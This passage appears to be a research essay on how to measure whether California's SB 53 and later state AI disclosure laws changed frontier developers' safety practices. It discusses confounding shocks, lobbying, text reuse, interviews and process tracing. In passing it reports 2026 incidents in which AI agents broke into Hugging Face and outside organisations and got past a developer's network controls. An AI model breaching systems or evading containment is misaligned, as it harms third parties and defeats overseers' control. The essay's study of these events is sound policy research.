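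Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced the result and then extended the original hospital data, which covered 1995 to 1999. The longer series showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state just before 1995, apparently because of contamination at a single large egg ranch. The outbreak was fading, partly because of stricter safety rules on egg farms, when the restaurant grades were introduced. Neighbouring Orange County had the same outbreak but did not introduce grades.

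| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County (grades from 1998) | 25.2 | 23.6 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County (no grades) | 24.8 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

In 1998 the rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in Orange County. Ho and colleagues also ran Jin and Leslie's model as if the other southern counties had introduced grades that year, though none had. The model estimated that grades had reduced hospital admissions in those counties by roughly 24% to 27%, about the same as its estimate for Los Angeles. The original comparison was misleading because the outbreak had been milder in most of California, so the rate there had less far to fall.

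In their reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the decline relative to the rest of California but accepted that it was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Such a spillover could explain some of the decline in 1998, but the decline began in 1995 or 1996, before anyone had proposed the grades, so the outbreak is the better explanation.

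That does not prove the cards were useless, because Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. They also warn, in the summary of an earlier version of the work, that a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, so a short study easily produces false positives, while better designs lack the power to detect even a substantial effect. Studies of AI safety have the same difficulty, because a few incidents and a few very capable models can change every developer's behaviour at once, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

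### The shocks of 2026

The first of these shocks came in April 2026, when Anthropic began a restricted release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, Mythos led the White House to consider government review of the most capable models before release, though the order issued in June made this review voluntary. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation also agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, as it already did with Anthropic and OpenAI.

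These agreements confound a study of SB 53's effects. If xAI's next system card describes more outside testing than its last, the federal agreement would explain the change at least as well as the state law.

Comparing kinds of risk can help separate the law's effect from that of Mythos. SB 53 treats biological weapons and cyberattacks alike, while Mythos mainly gave developers a reason to test for hacking. Suppose developers add six hacking tests and two biological tests per model after April. The four extra hacking tests probably reflect the new cyber capabilities. If the law affects both kinds of testing equally, it could have caused at most two of the added tests of each kind.

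A researcher can also end the study period before April, but that leaves about three months of data after the effective date. A developer may release only one or two models in that time, and it is too little time to hire specialists, design a controlled trial and publish the result.

The second shock came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had afterwards paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic, whose own models had broken into outside organisations during tests, announced that month that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped further training and tool use with its most capable models after another agent got past its network controls, according to the Press Trust of India.

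These changes in what developers do are larger than any that the framework revisions show. The companies made them after specific containment failures. SB 53's incident rules are an unlikely cause, because California had concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. On a quarterly plot, however, the changes would look like a response to legislation, because the Illinois law was signed and EU enforcement began in the same summer.

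The incidents could hide an effect of the law as easily as they could create the appearance of one. If a developer halts external evaluations because a model escaped from one, its outside testing will fall that quarter even if SB 53 encouraged more of it. Researchers should therefore mark the weeks of each pause in the data and run the analysis with and without them. The incidents are less likely to affect practices far removed from containment, such as uplift trials for biological weapons, though a pause in training may delay those too.

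### What the New York and Illinois dates can add

When a law takes effect in different places at different times, which economists call staggered adoption, researchers can use the places where it is not yet in force as the comparison group. The law's effect should appear in each place in line with the legal date there, whereas an outbreak or a new technology affects every place at once.

Jin and Leslie's study of restaurant hygiene grade cards had some of this variation, because each city in Los Angeles County could decide whether to make displaying the cards compulsory. The share of restaurants in cities that had done so rose from under 5% in the first quarter of 1998 to 80% by the end of the year. Jin and Leslie found no sign that the timing depended on restaurants' revenue or earlier hygiene scores. Restaurants improved almost as much where display was still voluntary. Jin and Leslie took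 this as possible evidence that voluntary disclosure works, but warned that those restaurants might have expected display to become compulsory soon. Ho and colleagues also point out that most large cities adopted the rule so quickly that the measure of adoption mostly reflects the passage of time.

The problem is worse for the state AI laws because a frontier developer, unlike a restaurant, sells everywhere. The RAISE Act and SB 315 will bind largely the same companies as SB 53, so on 1 January 2027 almost every large frontier developer will already be subject to a disclosure law. If SB 53 raised a practice index by 10 points, the RAISE Act might add one more, and no existing index can measure a change that small.

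Using developers that are already covered as the comparison group creates another error. Suppose a company becomes a large frontier developer in January 2027 and the laws raise its index by 5 points that year. The researcher compares it with OpenAI, whose index rises by 3 points that year because SB 53 is still slowly changing its practices. If nothing else changes either index, the estimated effect is 5 − 3 = 2 points, less than half the true effect. Only a comparison group of developers that remain uncovered avoids this error.

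The later laws are more useful for studying duties that SB 53 lacks. New York cuts the deadline for reporting most incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. Developers may need to detect and escalate problems faster to meet it. A researcher could compare changes in how developers handle incidents with changes in practices for which New York adds no requirements, such as uplift trials. But the individual reports are confidential, so outsiders would need the developers or the state to share response times.

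Illinois offers the best opportunity to study timing, because from 2028 auditors will check whether large developers follow their own frameworks. If audits affect what companies do, companies should start keeping better records of the tests they promised to run, and drop or fulfil promises they had been neglecting. Practices that no framework mentions should change less. California's law already makes those promises enforceable, so the comparison would show what regular audits add.

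Developers have known about the Illinois audits since at least July 2026 and have until 2028 to prepare, so the first audit summary will appear long after the "before" period has ended. Researchers will have to reconstruct that period from evidence that predates the bill's passage, such as framework versions and system cards from early 2026 and any test records the companies kept at the time.

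## Separating the law's effect from developers' influence on the law

California considered an audit requirement before Illinois did. A committee of the California Assembly added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025, but legislators had removed it by early September, after the technology industry objected. If SB 53 turns out to have changed little, the reason may be that disclosure does not work, or that the clauses most likely to have an effect never became law.

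Legislators may also copy developers' existing practices into law, so the compliance rate can overstate the law's effect. Suppose four of five covered developers already follow a practice that a clause requires, and the fifth adopts it because of the law. Compliance is 100%, but the law changed only one developer's practice. The law may have changed nothing if all five already followed the practice, even though compliance would also be 100%.

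Deletions cause a different problem. Suppose a bill contains ten duties, five of which would change developers' practices, and lobbyists get four of those five removed. That leaves six duties, only one of which changes anything. A study that finds a small effect would be right about that law, but would poorly predict the effect of a disclosure law that kept all ten.

Codification is easy to confuse with anticipation, because in both cases the practice comes before the law. If a developer started trials of biological-weapons uplift in August 2025 because it had read the July draft, it was anticipating the law, so the law caused the change. If it had run such trials since 2023 for its own reasons, and legislators wrote the bill to match, the law did not cause them. A practice older than every draft cannot be a response to a draft, but it could be a response to the general threat of regulation.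 Companies may have made voluntary commitments partly in the hope of avoiding regulation. A researcher should therefore specify whether the counterfactual is a world without SB 53 alone or a world without any prospect of a law.

### Why influence is hard to subtract

Besley and Case (2000), in *Unnatural Experiments?*, showed how this problem affects studies of American state policy, using the example of workers' compensation, the benefits that injured employees receive. States set these benefits in response to local economic and political conditions, which may also affect wages and employment directly. A simple comparison of generous and less generous states therefore mixes the effect of the benefits with the effect of those conditions. To separate the two, Besley and Case looked for an instrumental variable, something that would shift the policy without otherwise affecting the labour market,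 and used the share of women in state legislatures.

There is no obvious equivalent for SB 53. Differences between legislatures might explain why Illinois kept an audit duty and California did not, but the same large developers are subject to both states' laws, so no group of developers faces only the weaker law.

Companies can also shape a law after it passes. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) examines the internal grievance procedures that American employers set up for discrimination complaints. Civil rights law banned discrimination but left employers unsure how to show that they complied. Personnel professionals promoted grievance procedures as protection against lawsuits, employers adopted them, and courts increasingly treated them as evidence of fair treatment. A study that measured compliance by counting grievance procedures would have found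 that the law worked even if discrimination had not fallen.

The same thing could happen under SB 53. A developer must write a framework that describes how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and must then comply with that framework. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) quotes the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who said the bill was based on developers "defining their own safety protocols". If the leading companies settle on a cheap test for biological risk, regulators may come to accept that test as compliance. A researcher should choose a measure of practice independently, before the industry settles on one.

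### What SB 53 lost between July and September 2025

SB 53's drafting history is unusually easy to follow. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* lists amended versions from 8 July, 17 July, 2 September and 5 September, and the final text from 17 September. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, reproduces the bill with the amendments that its author, Scott Wiener, had agreed to. The committee heard the bill again on 11 September because, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the Assembly had substantially amended it since July. The next table compares the July text with AGORA's copy of the final law.

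| Subject | Mid-July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Detail in the framework | Describe each subject "in specific detail" | Describe how the developer "approaches" each subject |
| Outside evaluators of a model | Report their access before release, their independence and any restrictions on them | Summarise the extent of their involvement |
| Decision to release a model | Explain the reasoning and the limits of the assessments | Describe in the framework how reviews form part of such decisions |
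| Risk from internal use | Publish the assessments | Send the state confidential summaries |
| Ability to shut a model down | Disclose whether the developer has it | No specific duty |
| First model to reach a danger threshold | Report it to the Attorney General | No duty |
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Report every case | Report it if someone dies or is injured |
| Loss of control of a model | Report it if it causes death, injury or property damage | Report it if someone dies or is injured |
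| Audit of compliance | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million for the worst repeat violations | $1 million |

Some of these changes have already mattered. California concluded that the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The July 2025 wording would have required developers to report any loss of control that damaged property, with no minimum amount of damage. Whether the attack damaged property is arguable, but it would have been harder for OpenAI not to report it.

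The audit clause would have required an independent auditor to check whether a developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol and to identify any passage too unclear to judge, which is what OpenAI and its critics later disputed over GPT-5.3-Codex. The clause would not have required anybody to test a model, although CSIS describes it as a duty to retain a third-party evaluator. It also gave developers little reason to hire outside testers in the summer of 2025, because it would not have taken effect until 2030.

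The committee added the audit requirement because New York's bill and the governor's working group both favoured independent checks, and it chose 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the requirement's removal first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), in the San Francisco Public Press, describes the law as weakened after lobbying by the tech industry. According to CSIS, New York's bill also lost its audit requirement amid fierce opposition, while the requirement in Illinois's bill survived.

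A researcher can estimate the industry's influence by matching its requests with later changes. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups wrote to the legislature about the version of 8 July. At least six of their complaints correspond to changes in the final law:

- it no longer demands "specific detail"
- the Attorney General can no longer redefine which developers it covers
- its whistleblower protections exclude contractors
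- the ban on misleading statements exempts reasonable statements made in good faith
- a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident, not a "scheme, or course of conduct"
- risks from publicly available information no longer count

Legislators refused other requests, including one to define the law's scope by a model's risk rather than its developer's size. The matches don't prove that the letter caused the changes. Wiener may have narrowed the bill mainly to avoid a second veto. But the letter shows which clauses the industry expected to be restrictive. The groups objected to "specific detail" partly because a developer might become "beholden" to a safety technique in its published protocol after finding a better one. Their concern is reasonable, but in raising it they also admitted that detailed disclosure could constrain practice.

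### What the developers wanted

Anthropic published a proposal for a transparency law on 7 July 2025, the day before SB 53 first included publication duties. Anthropic explicitly intended the proposal to inform the legislative debate, according to CSIS, whereas companies write safety frameworks for themselves. The committee's July analysis cites the proposal when explaining a new threshold of $100 million in annual revenue, which legislators later raised to $500 million. But the proposal cannot account for everything in SB 53, which requires developers to describe how they secure model weights. According to CSIS, the proposal contained no measures to secure them.

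Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, after legislators had removed the audit clause. In a letter reproduced in the committee's September analysis, the company wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches. In July, the bill's sponsors had called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called them impractical. Both sides had reasons to exaggerate, so a researcher should check the developers' earlier practices directly.

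The committee's list of formal positions includes Anthropic among the supporters but does not mention OpenAI, Google or Meta on either side. Several trade associations opposed the bill or demanded amendments. Attributing an association's position to each of its members is risky, since the July letter mentioned "competing viewpoints in industry". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI did lobby against the bill.

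### Measuring shared text

One way to detect codification is to look for developers' own words in the bill. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* (2015), Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin similarly compared state bills with model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of businesses and conservative state legislators. Shared passages showed where legislators had borrowed the council's text, even if they had not acknowledged it.

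A simple measure counts sequences of five consecutive words:

overlap = five-word sequences in the clause that also appear in the earlier document / all five-word sequences in the clause.

SB 53's finding about aligning incentives and recognising leading safety practices is 24 words long, so it contains 20 five-word sequences. All 20 appear in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, an overlap of 100%. Another finding, about "targeted interventions", adapts a different sentence from that report. Its overlap is only 4/15, or 27%, partly because the legislature spelled out "artificial intelligence" where the report has "AI". Treating the two terms as the same word raises the overlap to 9/14, or 64%. Researchers therefore have to standardise abbreviations and legal terms before comparing documents.

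These passages came from the governor's working group, not from a company. If a developer had quoted the same report in its own proposal, comparing that proposal with the bill would wrongly suggest that the legislature had copied the developer. CSIS describes AI laws and voluntary commitments as products of "coevolution", in which many of the same companies, academics and campaigners took part. A researcher should compare the bill with as many earlier documents as possible and attribute each matching passage to the oldest document that contains it.

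Developers can also borrow wording from a bill. Anthropic's letter of support contains the phrase "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which matches the bill's definition of a safety framework. The bill's July draft already contained this phrase, so the letter is not evidence that the wording came from Anthropic.

Text matching is likely to miss a lot of developers' influence on SB 53. The council wrote its model bills for legislators to copy, whereas safety frameworks are technical documents that a legislature would have to rewrite. For example, the committee's July analysis justified a new clause on capability thresholds (the points at which a developer considers a model dangerous enough to need more safeguards) by describing them as "ubiquitous" in the industry and quoting examples from Google's and OpenAI's model reports. This is strong evidence that the clause codified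 industry practice, even though it shares little wording with either company's report. For SB 53, the sources that legislators cited are probably more informative than text matching.

### Sorting clauses and developers

The next step is to sort the bill's clauses. A clause is codified if developers already did what it requires, new if they did not, and deleted if it appeared in a draft but not in the final law. Researchers can use deleted clauses to see what happened to practices that legislators considered regulating but did not.

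Developers' practices differ, so the same clause can codify what one company already does and require something new of another. It is therefore better to classify each combination of developer and clause separately, then count how many developers kept the practices they had and how many adopted the ones they lacked. The figures below are invented.

| | Clause became law | Clause deleted |
|---|---|---|
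| Developer already had the practice | 19 of 20 kept it | 8 of 10 kept it |
| Developer lacked the practice | 9 of 20 adopted it | 2 of 10 adopted it |

Among developers that lacked a practice, 45% adopted it where the clause became law and 20% where legislators deleted the clause. This suggests that the law raised adoption by 25 percentage points. Among developers that already had the practice, 95% kept it where the clause became law and 80% where legislators deleted the clause, which suggests that the law raised retention by 15 points.

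Comparing developers that lacked a practice with those that had it, without using the deleted clauses, would overstate the law's effect. In the example, the share following the enacted practices rises by 45 points in the first group and falls by 5 points in the second, a difference of 50. Most of that difference would have arisen without the law, because a company without a practice can only gain it and a company with one can only lose it. The same comparison for the deleted clauses gives 20 − (−20) = 40 points.

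Subtracting 40 from 50 gives 10 points, which is less than the law's 25-point effect on adoption. The law also raised retention by 15 points among developers that already complied, and the comparison subtracts that effect (25 − 15 = 10). A researcher who assumed that the law could not affect those developers would mistake the 10 points for its full effect on adoption.

The comparison with deleted clauses is also biased if lobbyists had the most expensive duties removed, because developers would have been slower to adopt those practices and quicker to drop them even without a law. Suppose that, with no law, developers would have adopted 30% of the practices in the enacted clauses and 20% of those in the deleted ones. If they adopted 45% of the practices in the enacted clauses under the law, its true effect is 45 − 30 = 15 points, not the 25 points found by comparing them with the deleted clauses.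 A researcher could roughly estimate this difference between the clauses from adoption rates before July 2025. A researcher could also compare clauses of similar cost, for example by asking compliance staff to estimate the cost of each one without telling them which became law.

A clause deleted in California may also appear in rules elsewhere. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and the EU's Code of Practice already calls for independent external evaluation. Such a clause is a poor comparison for any developer that has to comply with the other rules.

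### One clause, step by step

To sort the clause on outside evaluators, the researcher starts with what developers did before the drafts. According to the 2025 transparency scores, Anthropic and OpenAI named their outside risk evaluators, while Google, Meta and xAI did not. Reporting on evaluators was therefore already normal for Anthropic and OpenAI but new for the other three.

Next, the researcher compares the July 2025 version of the bill with the final law. The July version would have required developers to report how long evaluators had access to a model before release, whether they were independent, and whether the developer had limited what they could say. The final law requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The researcher should split the clause into an enacted part (whether and how far outsiders took part) and a deleted part (their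 independence and the limits on what they could say). Access time doesn't clearly belong to either part, since a developer might mention it when describing the extent of evaluators' involvement, so it is safer to leave it out.

The researcher then reads the system cards published after the law took effect. If Google, Meta and xAI start to describe their evaluators' involvement but say no more than before about restrictions on those evaluators, the law is a plausible cause. If they report more about both, a general trend toward openness or the EU Code is a more likely cause. Meta is the most informative case because it had not signed the Code by late 2025.

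So far, this measures only disclosure, and Google may have used the same evaluators for years without naming them. The evaluators' records would show whether practice changed, but the September amendments may have made those records harder to get. According to the committee's September analysis, the amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions, which left outside red-teamers without that protection.

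This one clause gives only five combinations of developer and enacted duty. Adding clauses would not add companies, so researchers should still calculate uncertainty by company.

### Supporters and opponents

Developers' positions on the bill might also indicate how much the law would change their safety methods. If companies support laws that match what they already do, supporters should change their methods least once the law takes effect, and opponents most. A larger change among opponents would then be evidence that the law had an effect.

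A developer's position on a law is a poor guide to its practices. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 even though it already reported its risk-test results and named its outside evaluators. A company may oppose a state law because it would prefer a federal one, or because it fears stricter amendments later. It may support a law that costs it money if the law costs its rivals more. Anthropic was also the only large developer on the list of supporters, so the comparison would depend heavily on whatever else happened at Anthropic that year.

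Developers' positions on a law can also change. On 21 August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI said the request was part of an effort to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry".

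Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports a less generous interpretation from Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, an AI control systems company. Kimura argued that the expense could create a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had made a related point in a letter to Newsom a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state requirements: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura also accepted that the safeguards might be necessary. OpenAI could have both motives, and a researcher can study the law's effect without choosing between them.

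OpenAI said it had already strengthened its own safeguards, at "great cost and delays to frontier research". If California adopts the proposal, it will partly codify what OpenAI does now. The new duty might then change little at OpenAI and much more at companies without such monitoring. Researchers now have a rare chance to record practices before legislators draft a clause. They could ask every large developer which training runs it monitors, how quickly staff see an alert, and whether the monitor can stop a run. If they wait for a bill, developers could change their answers in anticipation of it.

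### When codification changes practice

Anthropic made the strongest case for codifying existing practice. It argued in its letter to the legislature that, without SB 53, developers of increasingly powerful models "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. If that is right, the law could preserve practices that competition would otherwise erode, because each developer could keep an expensive test without worrying that its rivals would drop theirs.

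Zhu's comparison of framework versions shows that developers continued to weaken their written commitments after SB 53 took effect. The law makes this more awkward but doesn't prohibit it, and a weaker commitment doesn't prove that the developer's practice changed.

To show that the law prevented retreat, a researcher would need to find that developers kept the practices the law covers more often than similar practices it left out, as in the top row of the invented table. The gap should be wider than it was before 2025, because legislators probably codified the most firmly established practices, which developers were least likely to drop anyway. The gap should also be widest when competition is most intense, such as in the weeks after a rival releases a much better model, when Anthropic's argument predicts the greatest pressure to cut testing.

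Federal preemption could provide a sharper test. If Congress overrode the state laws and developers soon dropped the codified practices while keeping others of similar cost, the laws had probably been sustaining those practices. If the practices survived, the result would be harder to interpret, because developers might never have needed the laws or might have come to depend on the practices while the laws were in force. The EU's rules would also still apply to most of these companies, so the most informative practices would be those that California requires and the EU does not.

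Codification can also affect developers that lag behind the leaders. The legislature gave these developers' inconsistent or insufficient reporting as a reason for acting. Evidence of this effect would be that developers without a practice adopted it faster after the bill than such developers had before it, mainly where the clause became law.

The quality of what the laggards adopt matters as much as the number. Codification would have spread a safety method if Meta or xAI began to run biological-weapons trials with a sample size and independent supervision comparable to Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but only wording if they instead added a paragraph about "appropriate evaluations" to their frameworks.

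## Interviews with practitioners and the tracing of single decisions

Two developers might add the same paragraph on biological-weapons trials to their system cards in the same month, even though only the first had changed a safety method. At the first, a biologist asked for a trial, a manager paid for it, and a lawyer described it afterwards. At the second, a lawyer wrote up a trial that the company had been running for years. A researcher could tell the two cases apart by asking the people involved.

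Interviews can also uncover options that a developer rejected, which seldom appear in its publications. A team may have proposed a trial with forty participants, lost an argument about cost and run one with eight. Staff may also know who had the final say, whether a bad result could have delayed the release, and whether lawyers softened a sentence researchers had written.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners of red teaming, which means attacking AI models to find their weaknesses. The researchers chose interviews partly because companies do much of this work in confidential settings that outsiders can rarely enter, and partly because interviews reveal why people do something as well as what they do. Nobody can observe what a developer would have done without SB 53, but someone who attended the budget meeting can make a better guess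 than an outsider.

### Whom to ask, and what to ask first

Researchers should choose which decisions to study before choosing whom to interview. For each developer, they could pick one test that it added, one that it dropped and one that it kept. The kept test is easy to overlook, but the developer may have cancelled it if not for the law. Each decision needs at least two interviewees with different jobs, because people in any one job are likely to know only part of what happened.

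| Interviewees | What they can describe | What they may miss or distort |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | How they chose and ran a test, and what they wanted to run instead | Legal advice that went only to senior managers |
| Compliance lawyers | Who wrote the framework and what they cut from it | Whether the testing changed; they may overrate the law |
| Outside evaluators | Their access, time and terms before and after the law | Arguments inside the company, which may also be a client |
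| Former staff | Rejected options and internal disputes | Anything after they left; some left unhappy |
| Staff of uncovered developers | Whether the same change happened without the duty | Pressure from the law that reached them through customers |

The interviewer should ask for the history of the decision before mentioning any law, perhaps opening with "How did this trial come about?" An interviewee who brings up SB 53 unprompted provides better evidence than one who says yes to "Did SB 53 influence this trial?", which is a leading question. The interviewer can then ask who proposed the trial, who objected, and what would have happened if the company had refused the money. The interviewer should ask about specific influences last and include one that cannot have mattered, such as a law that passed after the decision. An interviewee who credits that law is probably agreeing with whatever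 the interviewer mentions.

The wording of an interview invitation can influence the answers. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed people who try to bring ethics into technology companies' products. They told participants they were interested in the barriers and challenges of this work, which may have led participants to talk about barriers. If an ethics board agrees, researchers studying SB 53 could invite people to discuss "how developers choose safety tests" and mention their interest in the law only at the end of the interview, though many participants would guess it anyway.

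Interviewers should also ask for dated records, such as a budget request, a calendar entry or an early draft. The interviewee can read out the date and the stated reason without handing over the record. That may be enough to show that the company approved a trial in May 2025, before SB 53 contained any publication duties.

Interviewing the same people before and after a law's effective date reduces reliance on memory. In the first round, they would list the tests they expect to run on the next model and say which of those are most likely to be cut. The researcher would later compare their answers with what happened. It is too late to do this for SB 53, but the Illinois audits start in 2028, which leaves 2027 for a first round. Because the interviewees already know about the audits, the researcher should ask for two forecasts, one assuming the audits go ahead and one assuming they don't.

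### Why people decline, hold back or misremember

Confidentiality agreements are the most obvious obstacle. Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached declined because of such agreements or on the advice of company lawyers, and four of the 25 who took part refused to be recorded. Researchers can ask how a company reached a decision instead of asking about test results or model designs. They can also ask the company to confirm in writing what staff may discuss, as *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends for outside reviewers. But a company that gives permission may also choose which staff speak.

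The law gives interviewees little protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warned before SB 53 passed that a developer could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, which could leave an employee who reported it unprotected. SB 53 partly closed that gap by requiring large developers to comply with their published frameworks. But it protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not to academic interviewers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who is eligible for protection.

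Some company policies are more generous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. That would protect a former employee who criticised Anthropic's testing, but it doesn't release anyone from a duty of confidentiality.

Anonymity is hard to guarantee when SB 53 probably covers only about five developers. "The head of biological testing at a large frontier developer" describes perhaps five people, and their colleagues would recognise the story. A researcher could publish pooled results only, but then readers couldn't check an interview against the same company's system card. One compromise is for a trusted third party to match interviews to documents and release only whether they agree.

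Loyalty can distort what people say even in private. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites research in which groups behaved more dishonestly when their members shared a reward, and suggests that a model's release or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. Staff may also fear creating evidence of negligence by admitting that the company knew about a danger and did nothing. Anonymous surveys and private interviews help with both problems. Comparing people whose interests differ also helps. A compliance lawyer has some reason to credit the law, while a safety researcher may prefer to credit the team's own judgement. If both say that the company funded a trial because of the law, their agreement is stronger evidence than that of two lawyers, though less so if both have repeated the company's official account for a year.

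Interviews are vulnerable to hindsight because people revise their account of why they did something. Someone who pushed for a trial out of worry about a new model may sincerely remember it a year later as preparation for SB 53, because that is how the company came to describe it. Dated records are the best remedy, but they can also misstate motives, since staff may mention a law in a budget request simply because managers find legal duties hard to refuse.

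Self-selection is the hardest of these problems to fix. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to obtain their 25 interviews. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 researchers and also interviewed 25 of them. Suppose 15 of the 25 interviewees in a study of that size said that SB 53 had changed their work. The true share among those invited could be anywhere from 8% (15/182), if none of the 157 others would have agreed, to 95% (172/182), if all of them would have. Recording who declined and inviting people by role rather than through friends would make the sample less lopsided, but the range would stay wide. Interviews are therefore a poor way to estimate how common an effect is, though one well-documented case can show that the effect occurred.

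People who describe their employer's failures may be especially unusual. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Over 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and only 13% reported anonymously. Speaking out harmed career prospects in 43% to 57% of the cases. An interview is much less risky than a public accusation, but fear of harming their careers will keep some of the best-informed people from taking part.

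### What earlier interview studies found

The closest precedents come from privacy law. Bamberger and Mulligan (2011), in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had identified as industry leaders. The officers described programmes that went well beyond the text of American privacy law, which looked weak. They credited much of this to the Federal Trade Commission's enforcement and to state laws that require companies to tell people about data breaches. Breach notification is a disclosure duty, so this is some evidence that such duties can change how companies work.

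For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman studied engineers, designers and the lawyers who draft privacy notices, and found that the engineers and designers thought of privacy narrowly and gave it little weight when they built products. Waldman's later book *Industry Unbound* (2021), based on interviews with scores of technology workers and on internal documents, argues that much privacy compliance is symbolic, producing paperwork instead of protection.

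The two accounts can both be true. Leading privacy officers may have built serious programmes that had little influence on the engineers, and the studies covered different sets of people. Likewise, interviewing only heads of safety about SB 53 would probably make the law look more effective than interviewing the people who run the tests.

Ali and colleagues found a similar gap in AI ethics. Most of their 25 interviewees were current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. Product teams were usually friendly, but the ethics staff lacked the authority to insist on changes. Product launches took priority, the benefits of ethics work were hard to measure, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the work depended on. Reorganisations would also make research on SB 53 harder, because the people who made a decision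 in 2025 may have moved to other jobs by 2027.

The study distinguishes between two ways a formal policy can fail in practice. A company may not follow the policy at all, or it may follow the policy without achieving its purpose. The first happens when a developer promises an uplift trial and never runs one, and the second when it runs the trial after it has already decided to release the model. A researcher who asked only whether the trial took place would miss the second problem.

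Field and colleagues come closest to interviewing the right people. Their 25 participants included seven current and four former employees of frontier developers, a term they applied to five companies, the same five that SB 53 most likely covers. Almost all participants favoured transparency measures, although they disagreed about regulatory "red lines". Seventeen expected that companies or governments would increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use, where outsiders have the least information.

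The interviews took place in August and September 2025, around the time the legislature passed SB 53, so they record opinions from before the law took effect. The study was about AI systems that automate AI research, and support for transparency doesn't show that a transparency law changed anyone's work. No 2025 or 2026 interview or survey study of frontier-laboratory staff appears to cover whether a disclosure law changed their safety methods.

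### Testing rival explanations of one decision

Process tracing is a method for explaining a single decision. The researcher lists the possible causes, works out what evidence each would probably have left behind, and looks for that evidence. It suits research on SB 53 because it doesn't need a large sample and uses interviews and dated records as evidence.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four standard tests in his *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997). They differ in how much finding a clue matters and how much not finding it matters. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether SB 53 led a developer to enlarge its biological-weapons trial in March 2026.

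- A straw-in-the-wind test uses a clue that is only slightly more likely under one explanation, such as the company hiring more compliance lawyers that winter.
- A hoop test uses something that must almost certainly be true if the explanation is right. If nobody involved in the decision knew about SB 53's duties, the law can hardly have caused it, but their knowing about the law proves little.
- A smoking-gun test uses a clue that would be very surprising under any other explanation. An email calling the old trial too small for the SB 53 summary would be one. Its absence would prove little, because people don't write down every reason.
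- A doubly decisive test settles the matter either way. Full minutes of the only meeting that could approve the trial might do so, if they recorded the deciding reason.

Researchers can make these judgements explicit with Bayes' rule. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the law mattered, meaning that the developer would have decided differently without it, and let *E* be a piece of evidence. Then

P(*H* given *E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* if *H*) / [P(*H*) × P(*E* if *H*) + (1 − P(*H*)) × P(*E* if not *H*)].

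Suppose the researcher starts with a probability of 0.30 that the law mattered, and then finds an internal memo that names the statute as the reason for the larger trial. Such a memo might have a probability of 0.6 if the law mattered and 0.1 if it did not, since staff sometimes cite laws to win arguments. The new probability is

(0.30 × 0.6) / (0.30 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72.

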